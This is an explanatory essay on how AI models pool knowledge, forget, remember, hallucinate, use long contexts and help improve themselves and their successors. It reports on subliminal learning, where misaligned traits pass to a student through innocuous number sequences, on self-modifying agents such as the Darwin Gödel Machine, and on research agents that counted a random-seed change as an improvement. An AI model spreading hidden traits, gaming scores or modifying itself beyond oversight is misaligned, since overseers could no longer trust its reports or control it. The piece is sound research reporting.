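Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. It is the digital counterpart of the slow education that Hinton describes, and it works even if the two models have different designs or unrelated weights.

A digital teacher can give a student much more information than a human one. Naming one token out of a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. A digital teacher can also share its probabilities for all 32,000, and even the tiny ones are useful. Stellar Moments reports Hinton's example of a network that recognises pictures. Given a picture of a BMW, the network might assign a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". The student can learn something from those probabilities about what the objects have in common.

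In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean showed that a student network can learn from a teacher network about something missing from its own training examples. They removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train the student. The student could still learn about 3s from the teacher's probabilities for other digits, because the teacher gave an 8 that looked a little like a 3 some probability of being a 3. After they corrected the student's tendency to guess 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

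The student learns only what the teacher's answers reveal on the examples it sees, and it may also learn the teacher's mistakes. Companies that sell access to their models often provide only the text, without the full probabilities, so an outsider who distils from them gets much less information per token.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could also pick up traits that appeared nowhere in its training data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which the teacher gets an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. The student trains only on these numbers, which never mention cats, but sometimes becomes fond of cats as well. One student answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

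Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. It generally disappeared when the student and teacher came from different base models. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from numbers that a misaligned teacher had produced.

A short calculation shows why a common origin could matter. Suppose that teacher and student began with the same weights, and that the teacher's have since changed by a small amount Δ. For any given input, let J be the table showing how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Comparing the directions of the two changes gives

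Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step cannot move the student against the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. Imitating number sequences can therefore shift the weights partly towards a fondness for cats. The argument would fail if the student started from unrelated weights, because its J would be different.

The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't predict the size of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a low-cost form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If the effect depends on LoRA, developers who fine-tune all the weights may have less to worry about. But the paper's experiments use open models, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the LoRA explanation may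 not apply to the GPT results. Cloud and colleagues also found a similar effect when they trained all the weights of a small classifier of handwritten digits.

The finding means that when copies pool their knowledge, filtering unwanted content out of the training data may not be enough. A teacher with the same origin as its student could pass on a useful skill and an unwanted trait through the same data.

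### Why running instances do not learn from one another

Gradient averaging, merging and distillation all happen in training. Companies usually keep a model's weights fixed while customers use it, so if one instance discovers a better way to fix a bug in the morning, another instance facing the same bug that afternoon doesn't benefit. This is far from the hourly synchronisation Bostrom imagined in the AI Impacts excerpt. Today's instances could exchange that much information, but nobody has a reliable way to turn an hour of their experience into a good weight update.

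One difficulty is that experience seldom shows what the correct answer was. A customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Some customers will also try to teach the model something harmful. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, within a day of its release in 2016 because people had taught it to post abuse. The model could also store private information from one conversation in its weights and reveal it in another. Each update produces a slightly different model, which the developer would have to test again.

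Giving each customer separate weights would limit the spread of such problems, but it would make the service more expensive, because a chip could no longer read one set of weights for many users at once. Small LoRA additions make personal versions cheaper, though a skill learned by one customer's version would not reach anyone else's.

Copies pool their experience during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has many copies of a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and uses the scores to update the weights, which makes successful behaviour more likely in all later copies. This depends on tasks with usable scores, and it stops when the developer releases the model.

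### The problem of forgetting

Continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience without losing older abilities. Neural networks are bad at it. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. They called this catastrophic interference.

It happens because the same weights hold old and new knowledge. If g_new is the gradient for a new task and g_old the gradient for an old one, a small training step on the new task changes the old task's error by about

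−η × (g_old · g_new)

The product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so performance on the old task improves too. Performance on the old task gets worse if the gradients point in opposite directions, and the new training data contains no sign of this.

Some training methods limit how much a model forgets when it learns something new. Gradient episodic memory stores some old examples and adjusts any update that would worsen performance on them. Elastic weight consolidation estimates which weights matter most for old tasks and penalises changes to them. Replay mixes old examples into the new training. These methods need old data or an estimate of what to protect, and a developer has a lot to keep track of when a model has thousands of abilities.

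Large language models can still lose old abilities when they are trained on new material. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-Tuning* found this in models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights. Within that range, larger models forgot more, perhaps because they started with stronger abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA preserved more of a model's other abilities than full fine-tuning did, but taught it less programming and mathematics.

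The question was still open in 2026. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes how a small language model that learns from user feedback on the job sometimes improves and sometimes gets worse. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) addresses the loss of abilities in agents that keep adapting, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) proposes a benchmark for how well agents learn from experience over long periods.

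### Notes, skill files and retraining

Many developers avoid forgetting by leaving the weights alone and changing what surrounds them. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) treats the harness, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools, as the thing that should adapt. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) puts stored memories at the centre instead. An instance can write down what it found, and any other instance with access to the notes can read them a second later. (How well a single instance stores and finds such text is a separate matter.)

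A skill file is a more organised note that contains instructions, and sometimes code, for one type of task. An instance loads it when such a task comes up. Skill files are the closest working equivalent of Sotala's skill modules. One instance might spend a day working out how to file a difficult tax form, then write instructions that a million others could use.

But each copy has to read the file every time. One 3,000-token file takes up little of a million-token context window, but a thousand of them would not fit. Text also cannot convey everything a network learns in training, just as a chess guide helps a beginner but does not make her play like its author.

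Notes can also spread errors, as when the Hugging Face agents' message board spread the false belief about the grader. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites several recent studies of such failures. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) attributes the damage to the updating itself, and *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines failures caused by skill files. Another study, by Xiong and colleagues, found that when a new task resembles one in memory, an agent tends to produce much the same output as before. If the stored attempt was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. But a person can read a bad note and delete it, which is much harder to do with a bad change spread over billions of weights.

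The remaining substitute is retraining. A developer collects records of what instances did and includes the useful ones in the next version's training data. Every instance of that version then has those lessons in its weights, but the process usually takes weeks or months and passes on only what the developer chose to keep.

The delay can be much shorter for a narrow task. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described how it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model learned from whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions, and Cursor could release a new version and collect enough data for the next update in about two hours. That is close to Bostrom's hour, but this system gets a clear yes or no from users hundreds of millions of times a day.

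## Does a digital mind remember everything?

Notes and skill files are useful because a computer returns a file exactly as someone saved it. But a digital mind can still fail to remember, because remembering requires retrieving information as well as storing it. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue has stored the name but can't retrieve it. A language model has four kinds of memory, which fail in different ways.

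| Memory | What it holds | How exact it is | When it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned in training | Approximate | Further training can overwrite it |
| Context window | The text of the current task | Exact text, but the model may overlook some of it | The window fills up or the instance stops |
| External files and databases | Notes, documents, records | Exact text, if the instance finds it | Someone deletes or changes it |
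| Saved state | An instance's weights and text at one moment | Exact | Someone deletes it |

### How much fits in the weights

It is hard to count what a model has memorised, because it can often work out an answer it never stored. A model that can add does not need to have seen 212 + 391. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They then calculated

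bits memorised = bits in the strings − bits needed to write the strings down with the model's help

"How much do language models memorize?" measures how much of a string a model has memorised by how many fewer bits it takes to write the string down with the model's help. If the model has memorised the string perfectly, it takes almost none. As the researchers trained models on more strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in twice as many bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

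Bostrom's list, reprinted by AI Impacts, includes an estimate that the adult human brain stores about one billion bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 280 million weights could hold that much, and one with a trillion weights 3,600 times as much.

Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Bostrom calls the billion bits "one estimate" and adds that people may never fill their long-term memory, because they take in information so slowly. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, and if each held a single bit, they would hold 100,000 times his figure. The models that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings had at most 20 million weights, so applying their result to a model with a trillion weights is a long extrapolation.

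The capacity per weight also depends on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a set-up modelled on that of Morris and colleagues, but with random labels, and found about 0.8. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, a model with 1.25 billion weights, which is small by current standards, could hold Bostrom's billion bits.

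Training text is far larger than any of these capacities. Meta trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens it read, so it cannot have kept most of the text. Morris and colleagues found that when a model runs out of room for individual examples, it begins to learn patterns that many examples share, so losing detail seems to be part of how these models learn.

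Isolated facts take up a lot of a model's capacity because they share no pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

### Why facts come back wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

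A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout its training text, but a person's name doesn't indicate his birthday. The model also learns that a date usually follows the words "was born on", so even with no trace of the right date, it can produce a plausible one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues give a lower limit for such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They use a statistical method for estimating what a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once in the sample, many others are probably missing from it entirely. A model can still avoid stating falsehoods by always answering "I don't know".

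Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Developers who train their models to do well on these tests reward guessing.

The AA-Omniscience test takes a point away for each wrong answer. According to Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, declining to answer costs nothing, and a score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. If a guess is right with probability p, its average value is

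p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so guessing pays only when p is above one half.

Models answer the questions from what is in their weights, without a search tool. In Artificial Analysis's results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43, so it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining nearly three times out of four. Its error rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because the test keeps only questions that leading models find hard (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

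Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of wrong guesses, at 1%. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, guessed wrongly in 28% of the cases where it lacked the answer, less than a third of GPT-5's rate.

Developers can change this behaviour. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper by the developers of six Arabic and English models, reports that all six usually declined when they could not answer correctly. Two of the three leading models compared with them nearly always guessed. More reasoning has mixed effects. *HalluHard* (2026) found that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 declined more often than the ordinary version, especially on obscure subjects, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

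Models are still least reliable on rare facts. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models invent more about concepts that appear less often in their training data. In its experiments, models responded to nonexistent concepts much as they did to rare ones. Answers about obscure illnesses or legal terms therefore most need checking, but the users who ask for them may be the least able to check them.

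### How a model looks back over its text

The text in a context window is there in full, so an instance does not have to reconstruct it from the weights. It does have to find the relevant part. For each token it reads, the model calculates two lists of numbers: a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. To produce the next token, it calculates a third list, the query, and compares it with the key of every earlier token. The better the match, the higher the score s. The scores determine how much each token contributes:

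share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The model then adds up the values in those proportions. This process is called attention.

Suppose one token holds the answer, and its score is 10 points higher than that of every other token. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the token gets 73% of the attention if there are 8,000 others. With 128,000 others its share falls to 15%, and with a million to about 2%. The example shows how a model can store a sentence perfectly and still lose it in a long text. It doesn't predict how well any real model will perform, because real models do many of these lookups in every layer and can learn to produce larger gaps between scores.

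Because attention works by matching, the wording of a question affects how easily a model finds the answer. Suppose a long report mentions that Maria lives next to the Louvre. The question "Who lives next to the Louvre?" shares several words with that passage. If the question is "Who has been to Paris?", the model has to connect the Louvre to Paris itself, and many other passages may look just as relevant. A test called NoLiMa uses questions of the second kind.

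*General Decision Models* (2026) gave a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options. All three became less accurate as the text grew, although the longest version had only 16,000 tokens. In another test, they used evidence near the middle of the text least. On more realistic documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000.

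### A million tokens in practice

A model with a million-token context window can accept a text that long, but models often use such long texts poorly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Each score is an average over a range of lengths, with more weight on the longest texts. In one retrieval test, a model had to follow eight linked references scattered through the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85 out of 100 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and 50 over the whole range. GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47. These averages imply that the two models scored about 45 and 42 on texts of between 128,000 and a million tokens.

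Other abilities held up better. Both models still scored about 98 at classifying new items from labelled examples in the text, even over the full range. The decline also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score dropped by 8.5% when the longest texts were included, compared with an average of 24.3% and a worst case of 60.5%. Part of the decline occurred because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any text too long for a model's context window.

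Newer models have almost mastered simple recall. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models on texts of 512,000 tokens. The models were nearly perfect when the answer was a fact stated in the text, but did much worse when they had to keep track of changes. One task describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three hidden balls, and then a long series of swaps. The model then has to say where the balls on one table are. A person with pen and paper could get this right every time, but the models often did no better than random guessing.

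The task is hard because the final position is not written anywhere. The model has to apply every relevant swap in order, and one mistake can spoil the result. Some models tried to list the swaps one by one and ran out of space for their reasoning. Code would have made the task easy, but Yen and colleagues had told the models not to use it, so an agent with ordinary tools should do far better. But many real situations, such as the changing opinions of five people in a long email thread, are harder to turn into code.

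Models show similar weaknesses at shorter lengths when the questions are harder. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks, mostly at 128,000 tokens, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became more difficult.

Longer texts can also lead to more invented answers. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents, and their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when the text length rose from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. When asked about things that weren't in the documents, GLM 4.5 Air made up answers 3% of the time with the shorter texts and 12% with the longer ones.

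### Notes, summaries and search

An agent that works for days will produce more text than its context window can hold. It can keep the full record in files and search them, or write a summary and continue from that. If a search reduces a million tokens to the 5,000 that matter, the text is also short enough for the model to read reliably.

An agent that relies on saved notes can fail at several steps. Suppose it records an important fact 95% of the time, finds the note later 90% of the time and then uses it correctly 90% of the time. It succeeds at all three steps only 77% of the time, even though the file never changes. Finding the note is often the hardest step, because the agent has to realise that it has forgotten something before it will search for it.

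A summary has a different weakness. The agent must decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. If it shortens a million tokens to 10,000, it may drop a client's request, made on the first day, never to phone her at work. Each later summary can draw only on the one before it unless the agent goes back to the original text, which is a good reason to keep the full record as well.

*LOCA-bench* (2026) tests how well agents perform as their surroundings produce more information. When the descriptions of those surroundings take up 8,000 tokens, most of the models complete more than 70% of their tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 completes 96%. Accuracy drops quickly as the descriptions get longer. Once the text exceeds the context window, the software cuts off the earliest part, and the agent has to use its tools again to recover what it lost. On the longer tasks, the leading models did two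 to three times as well as the open models, probably in part because they fetched far more information with their tools. Skill at looking things up may therefore matter as much to an agent as the size of its context window.

### Returning to a saved moment

A saved instance takes up little space beyond the weights, because a million tokens of text is only a few megabytes. The operator can also store the keys and values the model computed from that text, so the model does not have to reread it.

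Suppose a law firm gives an instance 500,000 tokens of contracts to read, saves its state and then asks 200 questions, starting from the saved state each time. Every answer comes from an instance that has just finished reading, and no answer influences the next. The firm also avoids having the contracts reread 199 times, which would take almost 100 million tokens. Companies already reuse stored text on a large scale, as the OpenRouter figures showed.

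Shulman's example of replacing a tired upload with a rested copy assumed a mind that gets tired, but Sotala points out that someone might edit an upload to remove the effects of boredom and fatigue, and that a designed AI might never need boredom. Language models don't tire as people do, but the long-text tests suggest a rough equivalent. An instance with 900,000 tokens of old work in its context window is likely to overlook more than one with 50,000, and returning it to an earlier state removes the work added since then.

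A restored instance loses whatever it learned after the save, unless someone passes on a note. Restoring it also doesn't undo what it has already done. If it sent an invoice at noon and the operator restores it to its state at nine, it has no record of the invoice and may send another. To replay a run exactly, the operator needs the saved text and must also reproduce the model's token choices, which are normally partly random. Even then, tiny differences in how the chips do arithmetic can occasionally change a word.

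An operator can make an instance forget one particular afternoon and nothing else, which nobody can do to a person. If the weights have not changed, deleting the afternoon's text removes the memory from the instance completely, though other traces may survive in log files, sent messages or the notes of other instances. If the developer has since trained the model on the conversation, removing it from the weights is far harder.

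An instance restored from a saved state cannot tell from its own memory whether it is having a conversation for the first time or the thousandth. An operator negotiating with it could try a thousand opening offers on the same saved state, remember how each one went, and use only the one that worked best. Safety testers can replay situations in the same way.

### Which parts of perfect recall are real

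Computers can already store and restore information exactly, and humans can do neither. But a language model benefits from this only when the right text reaches its context window. Engineers are still working on getting the text there and getting the model to use all of it. Simple recall from half a million tokens is close to solved for the best models, but keeping track of many changes without tools is not.

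A large model's weights may encode more facts than any person knows, but they are not an archive, and the model has no stored text to consult when it gives a date or a name. It can learn to answer "I don't know" more often, or it can look the fact up.

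## How far can an AI system change itself?

Self-modification can be as simple as an agent saving a note that changes how the next instance behaves. At the other extreme, an AI system might one day design and train its own successor without human help. There are several kinds of change in between, and the deeper ones need much more access.

| What the system changes | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
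| Its instructions and notes | A reminder not to phone a client at work | Permission to write to a file |
| The program around the model | A better tool for editing files | Access to the code and a way to test it |
| Its training data | Practice questions that the model writes | A training run that uses them |
| Its weights | Extra training on a new document | A copy of the weights and chips to retrain it |
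| Its successor | A new design for the whole network | A large datacenter, for experiments as well as training |

Agents already rewrite their own notes and skill files when developers let them. This takes no special hardware, but better instructions only help a model use the abilities its weights already give it.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The program around a model controls which tools the model can use, how many attempts it makes and what happens to its answers. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a programming agent rewrite this program. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for an AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers tested each change instead, much as natural selection tests mutations.

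The experiment began with one simple agent, which had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent, which examined its own record on programming tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the new version worked and could still edit code, it joined an archive of possible parents. Agents with high scores and few offspring were most likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive had some chance.

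After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes were practical, such as viewing a few lines of a file at a time, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

The highest score among many is partly due to luck. The winning Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, about seven points more than on the full test. The improvement on the full test is still large.

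Two comparisons help explain the improvement. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes and never benefited from them. The system also made less progress when it kept only the latest version, because one bad change made the next improvement harder. The line of versions that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two that scored worse than their parents, which a system that kept only the best agent would have discarded.

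The new code also helped models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23% to 33%, so the benefit depended heavily on the model.

The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and the agent could not edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in computing fees, and the resulting agent still fell short of the best commercial agents.

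Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by measuring how productive all of an agent's descendants are, taken together, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has made gains in more than one field. All of these systems still rely on language models that somebody else trained.

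### Changing the weights by writing lessons

A model can influence its own weights by writing the text it will be trained on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. They gave a model with 7 billion weights a passage and asked it to write notes on what the passage implied. They then used a standard training procedure to update the weights on those notes, and the updated model answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

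The researchers repeated this with many candidate notes and used reinforcement learning to reward those that led to better answers. After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. Adding notes it wrote before the reinforcement learning raised this to 39.7%, and adding notes it wrote afterwards raised it to 47%. The model had learned to write notes that were slightly better for its own training than those from the much larger GPT-4.1.

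People still chose the passages, supplied questions with known answers and designed the training procedure. Each candidate set of notes also required its own small training run. As the model trained on more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones, a forgetting problem common to other forms of continual learning.

Companies now use models to produce training data on a large scale. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to generate and process such data. But the model trained on this data is usually a later version, and staff decide what goes into it.

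AISafety.info points out that current AI systems are hard to interpret, which limits self-modification, but that some kinds of self-modification don't depend on interpretation. Training, for example, adjusts the weights automatically, so nobody needs to know what a particular weight does.

To edit its own weights directly, an AI system would need to know which ones to change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues changed a small part of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later researchers found that such edits often failed to carry over to related facts. A model might give a building's new location but not the new country a visitor would need to enter. Nobody has a method for making a large model better at, say, chemistry by editing its weights directly.

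A model can read its own weights if someone gives it the file, but the file contains the same billions of numbers that its developers have, and the model has no special insight into them. Sotala imagined that designers might deliberately build an artificial mind that was easy to understand and could read its own design documents. Training has instead produced minds whose developers can describe how the learning worked but not most of what it put into the weights.

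### Helping to build the next model

Sotala also stresses how much a digital mind might gain by improving its algorithms, the procedures it uses to calculate. He cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

*AlphaEvolve*, a 2025 paper by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system that searches for improvements to programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1% because the calculation is a small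 part of the work.

In that last case, Gemini helped reduce the cost of training Gemini. But engineers gave AlphaEvolve a program to improve, wrote the test and decided whether to use the result. AlphaEvolve did not choose the problem or run the training.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more recent evidence about the company's own models. With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

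Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and large training runs have usually had many engineers working on their speed already. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the company can train its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful, because each one began with the same code.

Claude has also run an AI safety research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

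### Why a score matters so much

The systems with the largest gains had a quick and reliable way to tell a good change from a bad one. With such a test, an agent can try hundreds of ideas, even if most of them fail. Someone who wants a faster program can leave this search running overnight. The same method wouldn't work for finding a research question that will matter in five years, because nobody could score the candidates until then.

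A higher score can also come from luck. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes agents that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set to work improving a training program. They made real but small improvements, mostly by adjusting settings. They also counted a change of random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, as an improvement, though any gain from it was luck. If chance typically moves a score by half a point, the luckiest of 100 useless changes will appear to gain more than a point. Repeating the test with new seeds would catch this but take more computing.

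Karpathy found the agents "cagey" when he gave them open-ended ideas. The article compares AI systems to apple pickers who quickly collect the low-hanging fruit across a very large orchard and then slow down. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about 50 of a large collection of problems, while some 600 remained.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* ran a harder test using two research papers that were not yet public. Agents received each paper's central question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both pieces of research. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, but the study suggests that writing the code for research and knowing what to conclude from it are separate abilities.

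Anthropic's figures on research judgment also need careful reading, because they depend on which cases were chosen. The company took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore be useful as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck, but still be a poor replacement for the researcher.

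### How much of AI research is automated?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" refers to AL4 on a scale developed by Epoch AI, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction.

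More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. None was at AL5, where a system would have to spot a problem, decide what to do, test a solution and put it into use, all on its own. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from the company's internal messages and documents, and an outsider cannot check where the models drew the line between helping with a task and leading it.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026 and, by Rai's account of the filing, more than 90% in September. The typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024 and, according to the filing, more than 45 times as much in the third quarter.

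These numbers greatly overstate the effect on research. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure and says its 8-fold figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. People also have to review the code, which has become a bottleneck. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. The company believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

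In a November 2026 report, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the company was making as much progress in one year as it had previously made in about two. METR put the acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's staff still used Claude mainly as an assistant. Globaia reports that METR's estimate is higher than the one in Anthropic's own report on Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer models that were not yet public.

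A doubling is far less than the growth in code would suggest, and even a doubling may be an overestimate. METR used an index of tasks that are easy to check, and AI systems improve fastest on such tasks. The earlier period METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to readers, saying it could help competitors.

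*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October 2026 Epoch AI article by David Owen and Lynette Bye, gives the short answer "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An earlier Epoch AI article, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, describes a related measurement problem. Adjusting a small model is a clear task with a clear result, while a researcher may have to coordinate five projects and a million lines of code without any agreed sign of success.

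### Would the improvements feed on themselves?

An intelligence explosion, like the speed explosion, requires each gain to bring the next one quickly enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether gains would come that quickly.

Whether progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips depends on how much better AI speeds up further discoveries. Suppose AI algorithms become 10% more efficient, so that training a model of a given ability takes less computing. Growth accelerates if the resulting better models raise the rate of new discoveries by more than 10%, and slows if they raise it by less, even though AI is helping. Automating all research would not guarantee that growth accelerates, because useful ideas tend to become harder to find.

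Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. For the last number they use 6.5, which is about how many points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. The research gain per point therefore has to exceed

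1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

so each extra point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from one to the other had made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as its baseline and assumes that this model gave engineers no net help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If staff now work 4 times as fast, the gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though the 4-fold figure comes from Anthropic's staff and is probably too high.

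This result depends on uncertain estimates of how fast algorithms improve and how fast research effort grows. The paper also lists a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

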